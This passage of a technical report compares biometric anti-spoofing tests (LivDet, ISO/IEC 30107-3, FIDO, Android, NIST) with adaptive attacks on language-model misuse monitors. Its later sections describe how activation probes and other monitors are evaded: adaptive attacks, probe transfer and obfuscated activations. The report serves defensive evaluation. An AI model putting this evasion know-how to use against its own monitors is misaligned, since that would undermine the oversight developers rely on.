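However, the improvement is smaller than the table suggests. The average for 2013 has a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, so a few very bad results may account for most of that average. The 2017 test was also easier, because some people had contributed fingerprints to both the training data and the test, and an inexperienced operator had made some of the fakes.

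Liquid Ecoflex shows how much such details can matter. Fakes made of it were in both the 2017 and 2019 tests, with the same training data. Detectors recognised them very easily in 2017, but in 2019 they were about as hard to recognise as fakes made of the other materials. Micheletto and colleagues attribute the difference to the two advantages just mentioned and to changes in the detectors. An error rate for Ecoflex fakes therefore depends partly on who made them.

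### Fakes made by a new method

Until 2021, nearly all of the organisers' fakes required the cooperation of the person whose finger they copied. In 2013, the organisers tried fakes based on prints left on surfaces, but found them "far from being a real threat". A victim is unlikely to cooperate, so in 2021 the organisers made some of the fakes with ScreenSpoof, a technique that works from the prints people leave on their phone screens. These fakes were as effective as those made with the person's help, and sometimes more so.

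Casula, Micheletto and colleagues (2021), in *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition*, tested the detectors on two sensors, one made by Green Bit and one by Dermalog. On each, they compared fakes made by the conventional method with fakes made by ScreenSpoof. The training data contained only conventional fakes, and all the test materials were new. These are the shares of fakes that four of the detectors accepted as real:

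| Detector | Green Bit, conventional | Green Bit, ScreenSpoof | Dermalog, conventional | Dermalog, ScreenSpoof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LivDet21CanC1 | 29.98% | 25.00% | 0.18% | 59.06% |
| LivDet21DanC1 | 25.42% | 3.28% | 0.28% | 31.60% |
| JLWLivDetW | 8.16% | 54.44% | 2.84% | 40.24% |
| ALD_C | 31.82% | 83.28% | 4.74% | 60.09% |

On the Dermalog sensor, all ten detectors in this part of the competition accepted more fakes when the method of making them changed. LivDet21CanC1 missed fewer than 1 in 500 conventional fakes made from materials new to it, but more than half of the ScreenSpoof fakes. On the Green Bit sensor, seven of the ten detectors got worse and three improved. So a new method doesn't defeat every detector, but results on the old method poorly predicted which ones it would defeat.

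ALD_C rejected 0.43 percent of real fingers in the first Green Bit test and 0.45 percent in the second. A company that relied on complaints from honest customers would not have noticed that the detector was letting through five out of six fakes.

A fake also has to match the victim's stored template, which can offer some protection. When Casula and colleagues combined the detector ALD_C with a matcher, the complete system accepted 20.39 percent of the ScreenSpoof fakes on the Green Bit sensor, far fewer than the detector alone. But it had accepted only 1.5 percent of conventional fakes, so ScreenSpoof made an attack more than 13 times as likely to succeed. Adding a matcher can also make a system accept more fakes. On the Dermalog sensor, the detector JLWLivDetW accepted 40.24 percent of the ScreenSpoof fakes by itself, while its complete system accepted 74.38 percent.

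### New sensors

A detector may also learn the peculiarities of the sensor that took its training pictures. *LivDet2023* (Micheletto, Casula and colleagues, 2023) tested for this with four sensors. Teams received pictures of both real and fake fingers from two of the sensors, but only pictures of real fingers from the other two, whose make they weren't told.

On average, the detectors accepted 14.91 percent of fakes on the known sensors and 39.58 percent on the unknown ones. The average accuracy of the complete systems reflected little of this increase, falling only from about 88 to 84 percent, because it also counts honest users and strangers who present their own fingers. The change of sensor may not fully explain the increase, because all the test fakes on the unknown sensors came from ScreenSpoof, whereas those on the known sensors were a mixture.

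The winning detector, from Peking University, classified 97.54 percent of all pictures correctly, much better than the average, even though the team had trained it only on the two known sensors. They had designed it to keep information about fakes and suppress information about the sensor, which seems to have worked. However, the complete system rejected about 15 percent of honest users' attempts on the Green Bit sensor.

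In 2025, the organisers supplied no training data, and each team had to choose its own, so that nobody could tune a detector to the competition. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) reports that only three detectors for ordinary contact sensors took part. The one with the best balance accepted 27.3 percent of fakes and rejected 1.3 percent of real fingers. Another accepted only 16.4 percent of fakes, but its complete system rejected 99.7 percent of honest attempts. Two of the materials used with ScreenSpoof often got past the detectors more than half of the time, four years after the method first appeared in the competition.

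The same edition included fingerprints photographed with phones. The only entry was at least 95 percent accurate on iPhones and a Samsung Galaxy, models that were also in its training data. On a Huawei phone that wasn't in the training data, it was 56 percent accurate. About 53 percent of the Huawei test pictures showed fakes, so labeling every picture fake would have been almost as accurate.

### How new is a new fake?

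The record only partly supports the main lesson. Good results on known fakes overstated security, sometimes by a lot. But detectors performed well on fakes made from new materials in 2017 and 2019, so novelty alone can't explain the failures.

The materials used in 2021 suggest an explanation. The training data for that edition included fakes made of silicone and rubber, but none made of anything like glue. In the test, the detectors did better on three new silicone materials, which resembled the silicones in the training data, than on two glue-like ones. One of the glue-like materials had also been in the 2019 test, and detectors had far less trouble with it then, when the training data included wood glue. Micheletto and colleagues conclude in their review that the detectors couldn't recognise glue because they hadn't been trained on it.

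If this is right, results from a test on unseen fakes apply only to fakes at a similar distance from the training data. LivDet's organisers tested fakes made from new materials in 2017 and got reassuring results, then tested fakes made by a new method in 2021 and got alarming ones. Both tests were fair, and a developer who had run only the first would have had good reason to feel safe. The three detectors that did better on ScreenSpoof fakes show that distance is also hard to judge in advance.

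Adding training data helps if it covers what the detector was missing. In 2023, one company submitted two versions of its detector, and the one trained on additional data classified 87.11 percent of pictures correctly, compared with 90.12 percent for the other. It did especially badly on ScreenSpoof fakes. Another approach is to train a detector only on real fingers and have it reject anything that looks different, so that it doesn't depend on a collection of known fakes. The 2023 organisers supplied pictures of real fingers from the unknown sensors partly to encourage this. However, the winning team left those pictures out, so its success isn't evidence for the approach.

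Voice recognition has a similar competition, ASVspoof, which began in 2015. In its first test, detectors made more errors on fake speech from methods missing from the training data than on fake speech from known methods. The fifth edition, in 2024, added adversarial attacks, in which the attacker alters a fake recording to mislead a detector.

LivDet introduced an adversarial test in 2025. The organisers slightly altered images of fakes that the detectors had correctly rejected, without using any knowledge of the detectors' inner workings. They altered the digital images after the sensor had captured them, so the test is closer to an injection attack than to an attack with a fake finger. An attacker at the sensor would have to produce the same changes in a physical object, which is probably harder.

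Resistance to such alterations may not carry over to other attacks. ALD_C's training set included adversarially altered pictures to add variety, and it was the best of the 2021 entries that used only the competition's own training data. Yet it accepted 83.28 percent of ScreenSpoof fakes on one sensor and 60.09 percent on the other. Those fakes were made in a different way from the ones it had trained on.

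An average can also hide a weakness to a well-known fake. LivDet has a separate contest for complete fingerprint readers, hardware included. The best reader in 2017 accepted 1.62 percent of fakes overall but about 10 percent of those made of Play-Doh, a material that had been in the competition since 2009. In the 2015 contest, a reader that accepted 6.29 percent of fakes on average accepted 28 percent of the Play-Doh ones. An attacker who learns of such a weakness will use Play-Doh every time. For this reason, testers following the standard calculate the error rate separately for each attack species, a class of fakes made by a common method.

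## How are anti-spoofing systems tested and certified?

The main standard for testing biometric systems against fakes is ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose current edition dates from January 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023). It defines what laboratories should measure and report but sets no pass mark. Certification schemes and companies such as Google set their own pass marks, so a vendor's statement that its face scanner "meets ISO 30107-3" means little without the error rates and the name of whoever set the pass mark. Labels such as "Level 1" and "Level 2" in advertisements come from test laboratories or certification schemes, not from the standard.

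### Detector, sensor and full system

A laboratory can test a product at three levels. The first is the detector alone, which decides whether a presentation is genuine. The second is the capture subsystem, which is the sensor and its built-in checks. The third is the full system, which also compares the sample with the stored template and decides whether to let the person in.

A detector has two error rates:

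APCER = attacks of one species accepted as genuine / all attacks of that species

BPCER = genuine presentations rejected as attacks / all genuine presentations

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) corresponds to a misuse monitor's false negative rate, except that it always refers to a single attack species. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) corresponds to the monitor's false positive rate.

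Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, as it does for a misuse monitor, so either rate is only useful if the tester holds the other fixed. Busch explains that a laboratory may report a figure such as the BPCER20, which is the share of genuine presentations rejected when the threshold lets through 5 percent of attacks, or 1 in 20. He advises against the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where both rates are the same. A bank and a gym would probably want different thresholds, and neither has much reason to choose the one where the rates are equal.

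The main measure for the full system is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of attacks of one species that end with the system accepting the attacker as someone else. A system could achieve an IAPAR of zero by rejecting everyone, so the 2023 edition introduced a measure that adds the share of honest users rejected to the IAPAR. The 2025 LivDet entry that rejected 99.7 percent of honest attempts would score very poorly on this measure, however few fakes it accepted.

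A tester's access to the product limits what they can measure. Goicoechea-Telleria, Fernandez-Saavedra and colleagues (2016), in *An Evaluation of Presentation Attack Detection of Fingerprint Biometric Systems*, attacked four fingerprint sensors with ten types of fake fingerprint. They had no access to any detector inside the sensors, so they couldn't calculate an APCER. Instead, they counted how often a fake produced an image good enough to match the real finger.

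### Why the worst species counts

Suppose a laboratory tests a face scanner with three species of fake. (The numbers are invented.)

| Species | Attacks | Accepted | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Video on a phone screen | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Silicone mask | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All attacks together | 450 | 21 | 4.7% |

The 4.7 percent average understates the risk from an attacker who knows about the masks, because that attacker will use one instead of a photo. Over three independent attempts, an attacker using masks has a 66 percent chance of getting in at least once, compared with the 13 percent calculated from the average.

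The average also depends on how many attacks of each kind the laboratory runs. If it had tested 2,000 photos instead of 200 and the scanner had still accepted 1 percent of them, the average would have dropped to 1.7 percent, although the scanner would be no harder to fool.

ISO/IEC gives a more extreme example with ten species. One system detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, for 90 percent overall. Another detects 85 percent of attacks from each species. The first has the better average but is less secure, because anyone who discovers the tenth species can get in every time. However, the first system is the better choice if something else prevents attackers from using that species, as a guard at the door might if it were a mask.

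The fingerprint experiment shows how far the worst case can differ from the average. The table gives the shares of fakes that matched the real finger when its owner had helped make them.

| Sensor | All fakes | Most successful species |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal | 6% | White glue, 20% of 20 attacks |
| Capacitive, first | 1% | Fresh Play-Doh, 3% of 247 attacks |
| Capacitive, second | 1% | Play-Doh after 30 minutes, 7% of 56 attacks |
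| Optical | 10% | Silicone, 33% of 6 attacks |

The last row also shows a weakness of the worst-species rule. Two of six silicone fakes succeeded, and with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 78 percent. When a laboratory tests many species with a few attempts each, one may have the highest success rate by chance. This matters little for the optical sensor, which also accepted 28 percent of 32 gelatin fakes and 27 percent of 30 fresh Play-Doh fakes.

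### How hard is the attack?

A fake that anyone can make from modelling clay is a bigger problem than one that requires a specialist and a month's work. The standard therefore uses the idea of attack potential, a measure of the knowledge, skill, resources and motivation an attacker needs. The scoring method comes from the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. An evaluator gives an attack points for five factors and adds them up, with more points for a more demanding attack. Goicoechea-Telleria and colleagues scored their fakes this way:

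| Factor | What the evaluator considers | Play-Doh | Latex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time needed to prepare and carry out the attack | 0 | 1 |
| Expertise | Skill the attacker needs | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Need for non-public information about the product | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Amount of access to the product needed | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | Tools needed, from ordinary to custom-made | 4 | 4 |
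| Total | | 5 | 6 |

All ten attack species scored 5 or 6, which the Common Criteria classify as Basic, the lowest category. A product that a Basic attack can defeat gets no resistance rating.

The score measures how difficult an attack is, not how likely it is to succeed. Latex fakes scored one point more than Play-Doh ones, but none of the 31 latex attacks on the optical sensor succeeded, while 8 of the 30 using fresh Play-Doh did. The researchers also found attack potential difficult to measure and wanted more specific rules for scoring it.

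ISO/IEC 30107-3 combines an attack's difficulty and success in one figure, the APCER at a given attack potential. This is the error rate for the most successful species that a particular kind of attacker could use. In the invented example, photos and phone videos take little effort, whereas a custom silicone mask costs more than 3,000 dollars, according to Busch. If the mask belongs in a higher category, the scanner's error rate is 2 percent against the weaker attacker and 30 percent against the stronger one. A gym might accept these rates, but a bank probably wouldn't.

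A separate standard, ISO/IEC 19989-3 (ISO/IEC, 2020), describes how to include anti-spoofing in a full Common Criteria evaluation. It divides the work into functional testing and a vulnerability assessment. In functional testing, the evaluator checks whether the detector works as intended, with a minimum number of tests and a maximum error rate. In the vulnerability assessment, the evaluator tries variations of the fakes to find weaknesses, then rates the attacks that succeed and the product's resistance to them. A product can pass every functional test and still have a weakness that a slightly different fake would expose.

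### Pass marks

The FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, certifies fingerprint readers and other biometric components that people use to log in. It also certifies software that checks a new customer's face against an identity document. Google sets its own requirements for Android phones and sorts their biometric systems into three classes, of which Class 3 is the most secure. The table shows the limits on successful attacks given in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) and in Android's published testing instructions.

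| Scheme | Limit for any one species | Limit for all species together |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO login components, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% | None |
| FIDO login components, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% | None |
| FIDO remote face verification | 7% | 4% |
| Android Class 3 | 40% (7% strongly recommended) | 7% |
| Android Class 2 | 40% (20% strongly recommended) | 20% |
| Android Class 1 | 40% (30% strongly recommended) | 30% |

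FIDO applies the worst-species rule strictly, but Android mostly relies on averages. Android also sets limits for easier attacks (Level A) and harder ones (Level B), which for Class 3 are 7 and 20 percent. Even so, a phone that accepted 40 percent of attempts with one Level B species and none with 13 others would average about 3 percent and could meet the Class 3 limits on fakes. Class 3 also requires that someone who takes over the phone's operating system can't inject false biometric data.

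The two schemes also differ in how they count fakes that the sensor doesn't respond to. FIDO counts these as failed attacks, while Android leaves them out of the total. Suppose a tester presents 100 fakes, the sensor doesn't respond to 40 of them, and the phone accepts 6. The rate is 6 percent by FIDO's method but 10 percent by Android's, so the same result would pass FIDO's 7 percent limit and fail Android's.

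A FIDO draft from January 2018 allowed up to 20 percent of attacks to succeed for most attack types and up to 50 percent for the rest. FIDO lowered the limit to 7 percent in 2020, and in 2021 it added a lower certification level with a limit of 15 percent. It added deepfake videos to the list of attacks in 2023. The list of changes for version 16 of Android's requirements includes none to the biometric limits (Android, 2025).

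Seven percent is a generous limit. A component at FIDO's BioLevel 2+ must accept fewer than 1 in 10,000 strangers who present their own finger or face, but it may accept 700 in 10,000 fakes. If a device accepted 7 percent of fakes and allowed five independent attempts, an attacker would get in about 30 percent of the time. Attempts with the same fake tend to succeed or fail together, so the real chance is probably lower. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports criticism that a system should accept closer to 1 percent of fakes to be called strong.

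The third edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidelines on digital identity recommended a limit of 10 percent. According to iProov (2025), a company that sells face verification, the most significant update in the fourth edition, SP 800-63-4, is the controls against injection attacks and forged media such as deepfakes.

### What happens in a FIDO test

FIDO requires an accredited laboratory to test 14 species of fake, six from Level A and eight from Level B. The laboratory recruits 15 people and makes one fake of each species for each person, or 210 fakes. It presents each fake ten times, for a total of 150 attacks per species and 2,100 overall. To meet the 7 percent limit, the product may accept at most 10 of the 150 attacks from any species. Face verification software must also accept no more than 84 of the 2,100 attacks.

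The laboratory has to check that its fakes are convincing, for example by trying them on a similar system with no detector. Otherwise, poor fakes would make a product look safer than it is. ISO/IEC recommends assuming that attackers always use the best possible fakes, because nobody knows how skilled attackers will be.

Before measuring a face scanner's error rate under Android's procedure, testers move a fake face up, down and sideways in steps of 10 degrees and record where it unlocks the phone. They then run the measured attacks from the most successful position, because the rate should only come from attacks on the system's weakest point. This is closer to how an attacker would behave than presenting every fake in the same way, but the search covers only position and other details of the presentation, not new kinds of fake.

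### How much 150 attacks can show

Suppose a product accepts none of the 150 fakes of one species. This doesn't mean that it would never accept one. If the true acceptance rate is p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. With 150 attacks, the bound is 3/150, so a perfect result shows only that the rate is probably below 2 percent.

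Even this assumes that the attacks are independent, which isn't true of ten presentations of the same fake. In the extreme case where each fake either always works or never does, the 150 attacks provide no more information than 15, and the upper bound is about 18 percent. The correct bound lies between that figure and the one for independent attacks, so a laboratory would learn more from 150 different fakes than from 15 fakes presented ten times each.

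A product that only just passes by accepting 10 of 150 attacks has an observed rate of 6.7 percent, but the 95 percent upper bound on its true rate is about 11 percent, again assuming independence. FIDO requires a margin for statistical error when it measures how often a product accepts strangers or rejects honest users, but for fakes it only counts the successful attacks.

However, having to pass with every species makes the test stricter than the limit alone. A product with a true rate of exactly 7 percent has a 52 percent chance of passing with one species, but only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing with all 14. A product with a true rate of 3 percent for every species would pass about 92 percent of the time. The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limit for this reason, so most certified products probably have true rates below 7 percent against the fakes in the test.

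Much lower rates are hard to demonstrate. To show with 95 percent confidence that a product accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000 fakes of one species, a laboratory would need to run about 3,000 attacks and have them all fail. At 30 seconds each, this takes 25 hours, or 350 hours for 14 species. Testing how often a product accepts strangers is much easier because a computer can compare stored samples. FIDO gets 29,890 pairings from 245 people this way. Stored samples often can't be used to test anti-spoofing because many detectors rely on extra sensors whose signals are hard to record and replay.

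Running more attacks reduces only the random error in the measured rate. ISO/IEC warns that another tester could get a higher or lower rate with the same species of fake, because results depend on the tester's experience and resources, and practice can make a fake more effective. Two laboratories may therefore disagree about a product even if both have run thousands of attacks.

### NIST's test of face software

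NIST ran the broadest public comparison of face anti-spoofing software. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on ordinary photos and videos. The tests covered impersonation, such as getting into someone else's bank account, and evasion, such as entering a casino unrecognised. The still-photo tests used nine types of attack for evasion and five of these for impersonation.

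Accuracy varied widely between algorithms and between types of attack. Software from several developers was good at detecting printed photos, images replayed on a screen, protective face masks and flexible silicone masks. For some other types of attack, every algorithm tested had a high error rate.

Combining products may help somewhat. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that several algorithms together did better than one alone, and that the best software catches most spoofing attempts. Both findings apply only to the attacks tested. Some specialists were less optimistic than the trade press. In slides for a talk on FIDO, Schuckers (2025) describes presentation attack detection as "still not a solved problem".

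NIST kept its test images secret, so developers couldn't tune their software to them. But descriptions of every attack were already public, so developers could have prepared for each type. The test left out depth cameras, infrared light and challenges such as changes in lighting, so a phone with special hardware might do better than the software NIST tested.

### Attacks that the tests leave out

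ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the capture device, so it leaves out injection attacks. It also excludes any assessment of the whole system's security or vulnerability. FIDO's rules for remote face verification do address injection, but the vendor only has to document its protections, and the laboratory checks the documents. The FIDO Alliance says future versions may require the laboratory to try injection attacks.

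Even at the sensor, no laboratory can test a representative sample of fakes. To measure how often a fingerprint reader confuses strangers, testers can recruit people who resemble its future users and expect similar results from a different group. Fakes have no comparable population to sample. ISO/IEC points out that a material's age, thickness, moisture, temperature and mixing ratio can all affect how a detector responds to it, so testers could easily define tens of thousands of kinds of fake from current materials alone. Testing them properly would mean presenting fakes to the sensor hundreds of thousands of times, and the results still wouldn't apply to new materials.

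Testing more species helps only up to a point. For mobile devices, ISO/IEC (2024) raised the recommended minimum from three species to six, and FIDO uses 14. FIDO also requires the laboratory to tailor four of the eight Level B species to the technology in the product, which should expose some weaknesses that a standard set would miss. But the laboratory must give the vendor the recipes and materials well before the test. This makes the test fairer and easier to repeat, but it also lets the vendor prepare for those fakes, with notice that an attacker would not give.

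A Common Criteria evaluation goes further, since the evaluator looks for variations of a fake that get past the system. ISO/IEC 30107-3 also has a clause on repeated testing to identify effective fakes. The results of such a search depend on the evaluator's skill and time, and a determined attacker may have more of both.

A test may also leave out an entire kind of attack. Android's face tests mainly use copies of the victim's face, such as photos and masks. They don't cover patterns or arrangements of LEDs that might fool the scanner without looking like the victim. When Google wrote the test instructions, nobody had shown that such an attack worked against scanners that measure depth, but Google described a future success as "both possible and plausible".

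## What changes when the attacker designs around the monitor?

LivDet and FIDO's laboratories mostly present the same kinds of fake to every product. An attacker targeting one product can do better by learning how it works, trying inputs on it or on a copy, and keeping whatever gets through. Security researchers call this an adaptive attacker. Many machine learning defences looked strong against standard attacks and then failed against adaptive ones, so researchers in that field now give little weight to results on a fixed set of attacks.

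### What makes an attack adaptive

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an attack as adaptive to a family of monitors if the attacker, while constructing it, runs at least one monitor from the family and uses its score or decision to produce or choose the attack. An attack is non-adaptive if its construction does not depend on the output of any monitor in the family. A family might be all the probes that one training method can produce, so an attacker can be adaptive without access to the probe that guards the real service.

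Under this definition, a person who rewords a request until the model stops refusing is non-adaptive, because they are responding to the model, not the monitor. LivDet's usual test is also non-adaptive, since every detector gets the same fakes. Android's face test is adaptive, because the testers use the phone's responses to position the fake.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) uses "adaptive" more broadly, for any adversary who adapts to the details of the defence. Someone who reads about a monitor and works out a weakness on paper is adaptive in this sense but not in the narrower one. A low miss rate on "non-adaptive" attacks can therefore mean different things in different papers.

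Aremu and colleagues measure an attack's success by its evasion rate at a fixed false positive rate:

evasion rate = harmful answers the monitor doesn't flag / all harmful answers

The formula leaves out requests that the model refused, which makes sense because a refusal is no use to the attacker. But the resulting rate doesn't show how much work the attack took. If 1,000 attempts produce 100 harmful answers and the monitor misses 50 of them, the evasion rate is 50 percent, although only 5 percent of the attempts succeeded.

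### What the attacker can see

An attacker's access to the monitor limits how far they can adapt to it. Researchers usually distinguish these levels:

| Access | What the attacker has | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The monitor's design and parameters | The developer's own test team |
| Black-box | The monitor's responses to chosen inputs | A user who can see which requests the service blocks |
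| No-box | Knowledge of how the developer built the monitor | A reader of the developer's published paper |

An attacker can try to learn about two systems, the monitor and the model whose activations it reads. When a company serves a model whose parameters anyone can download, the attacker can study the model in full but has no access to the monitor. If the model is closed, like Claude or Gemini, an outsider has neither system's parameters.

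Whether an attacker has black-box or no-box access depends partly on how the service responds to flagged requests. If it visibly blocks them, the attacker can use every request to test the monitor, though the result is unreliable because a refusal may come from the model instead. If the monitor only alerts the company's staff, the attacker can't tell whether a request was flagged.

White-box tests are the most informative, even though few outsiders will ever have white-box access to a commercial monitor. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a monitor that withstands the best white-box attack will also withstand attacks made with less access, but the reverse doesn't hold. A monitor that fails a white-box test may still be hard for an outsider to evade, so the failure is a warning but doesn't predict that outsiders will succeed.

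### How NIST classifies attackers

In its current taxonomy, NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attack can happen during training, for example through false training data, or once the system is in use. The attacker's goal can be to disrupt a service, make a system give wrong results, or extract private information. For generative AI, NIST adds a fourth goal, "misuse enablement", which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

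Evading a misuse probe fits two of these categories. The probe is an ordinary classifier, and NIST calls making it misclassify an input an integrity violation. For the language model behind it, the same input is misuse enablement. Flooding a monitor with harmless prompts that trigger it comes closest to the goal of disrupting a service. NIST's real-world examples of evasion also include the use of fake faces against biometric checks. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

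NIST adds a grey-box level of attacker knowledge between white-box and black-box, for instance for an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. It classes adaptive attacks as white-box. Aremu and colleagues implicitly disagree, because their attacker is adaptive with only no-box access. Their scheme seems more useful for activation monitors, because what an attacker knows about a monitor is separate from whether they can run it. An attacker can learn a lot about a monitor from a published paper without being able to run it at all.

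According to NIST, recent black-box attacks can also evade classifiers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. This figure may not carry over to language models, because an attacker can't change a word very slightly, as they could a pixel's brightness. NIST names this and the need to preserve the text's meaning as two of the main difficulties of attacking systems that read text.

### Defences that looked strong

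In 2004, researchers showed that an attacker could mislead the linear classifiers then used in spam filters, which worked on the same principle as a linear probe. In 2013, two groups found an effective way to mislead neural networks too. Many proposed defences followed, mostly for image classifiers, where the attacker may usually make only changes too small for people to notice.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper claimed its defence would hold against an attacker with white-box access. The researchers broke six completely and a seventh partially, while staying within the limits each paper set on the attacker. On a standard collection of small photographs, classifiers using four of the broken defences labelled between 0 and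 9 percent correctly under attack, compared with 95 percent for an ordinary classifier that is not under attack.

All seven defences had the same flaw. Attack software usually relies on the gradient, which indicates how each small change to an input would alter the classifier's output. The defences made the gradient useless or misleading, so the standard software failed to find pictures that fooled the classifier. Such pictures still existed, and better software found them. The original testers had mistaken the failure of a particular tool for the strength of the defence.

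The other two defences didn't have this flaw. One was adversarial training, in which developers attack their own classifier and train it on the results. Athalye and colleagues found nothing to contradict its developers' claims, so a defence can survive an adaptive test. But the classifier labelled only 47 percent of the photographs correctly under attack.

Researchers responded by testing their defences adaptively. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To see whether this had helped, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked 13 recently published defences and got past all of them. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas and reported every one they chose, so they didn't simply pick easy targets. They sent their findings to the developers of each defence, and all but one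 team replied, agreeing that the attacks worked.

Many of the original tests were described as adaptive but weren't, because developers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without rethinking it for their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and used only well-known tools. Tramèr and colleagues said that the ideas behind the defences might still have some value, but a developer would need a strong adaptive test to show it.

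*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) repeated the exercise with a newer image classifier and found it only very slightly robust. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) had similar results with activation monitors. They reduced some probes' recall, the share of harmful inputs they catch, from 100 percent to 0, though certain probe designs were more robust.

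### Stating what the attacker may do

The guidelines by Carlini and colleagues start with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A threat model for a misuse probe might describe someone who wants usable instructions for a phishing campaign, has read the developer's paper about the probe but can't run the probe, and can send up to 1,000 text prompts. Without a threat model, a claim that a monitor is "robust" either can't be refuted or is trivially false, because an attacker with unlimited powers could switch the monitor off.

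Testers must also stay within the threat model to disprove a developer's claim. If the developer claims only that a classifier withstands changes up to a certain size, fooling it with a larger change doesn't disprove the claim, though the result may be worth publishing.

A size limit makes little sense for misuse, since a user can type anything. Carlini and colleagues discuss a closer parallel, malware detection, where the attacker may rewrite the program freely as long as it still does its harmful job. Likewise, anyone testing a misuse monitor has to check that the model's answer is still harmful and useful.

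Under the guidelines, testers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, because beating such an attacker is the "absolute bare-minimum". This seems a little too strict for misuse monitoring. Many people who misuse a chatbot probably know nothing about its monitors, and a developer has good reason to measure how many of them the monitors catch. But that measurement can't replace an estimate of how well a monitor will do against someone who has studied it.

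### Tailoring the attack

Running published attacks with their usual settings isn't enough to test a new defence, even if they are the best available, because their designers tuned them to earlier defences. The tester should ask why the new defence might stop an existing attack, then adapt that attack or design another. The attack must also target the complete system. For a cascade, an input counts as a success only if it gets past both the probe and the classifier behind it.

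Tramèr and colleagues describe their work on each of the 13 defences, from first reading the paper to the final attack, including the hypotheses they formed along the way, because earlier papers had usually shown only the attack that worked. They conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated, since no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences. This makes it hard to certify monitors consistently. FIDO can give every laboratory the same list of fakes, but an adaptive test depends on the tester's ingenuity, so an unskilled tester can pass a monitor that a better one would defeat.

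### Was the attack any good?

A monitor may stop an attack because the monitor is strong or because the tester made a mistake. Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks to tell these apart. Giving the attacker more room to change the input should raise the success rate. Adaptive attacks should do better than all others. White-box attacks, which can use a probe's weights, should do better than black-box attacks, which can't. If a white-box attack does worse, it must be badly built, since its designer could have ignored the weights and copied the black-box attack. The tester should also try the attack on an undefended system, and on defences that others have already broken, to see whether it works at all.

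A further check for attacks on image classifiers is to let the attacker change a picture without limit. Every attack should then eventually succeed, so a success rate below 100% points to a faulty attack. This check doesn't carry over directly to misuse monitors, because an attacker with no limits could turn a request for a phishing email into one for a birthday email, which would pass the monitor but wouldn't count as a successful attack. Nobody knows in advance what success rate a perfect attacker would achieve against a misuse monitor, so weak attacks are harder to recognise.

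Another recommendation, from Carlini and colleagues, is to count every request on which at least one attack works. Suppose a tester tries two attacks on 100 harmful requests. The first gets 40 requests past the monitor and the second gets 35, with 20 requests in both groups. The worst-species rule from biometrics would give 40 percent, the rate for the better attack. But an attacker can choose a different attack for each request, so the recommended method counts 40 + 35 − 20 = 55 requests, or 55 percent. This rate can never be lower than the rate for the best single attack. It assumes that the attacker knows which attack will work on which request, or can try both without being caught.

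A deliberate search can find failures that random testing would almost certainly miss. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so even a failure this rare may matter.

The guidelines also ask developers to report how well the system performs when it isn't under attack, and to release the code and the trained model. When Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could still pass every item on their checklist, and that some of the best defences fail some items.

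### Probes tested both ways

Aremu and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains by adapting to an ordinary probe on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used the probe as a comparison for their own monitor, which relies on a secret key, and set its threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless inputs. The probe missed 75 percent of the harmful answers in the non-adaptive version of an automated attack. The miss rate rose to 93 percent in the adaptive version, where the attacker could consult a separately trained probe but not the one under test.

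The attacker didn't need access to the monitor's actual probe. Aremu and colleagues' explanation is that anyone who trains a new probe will find much the same direction in the model's activations, so an input that gets past one probe tends to get past another. This fits the results, but those results come from one attack on one small model, and a language model classified which answers were harmful.

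The probe's miss rate also varied widely against attacks that weren't adapted to it, from 33 to 86 percent across four families of published attacks. Even on a family where its AUROC was 0.95, the probe missed 62 percent of attacks at the strict threshold.

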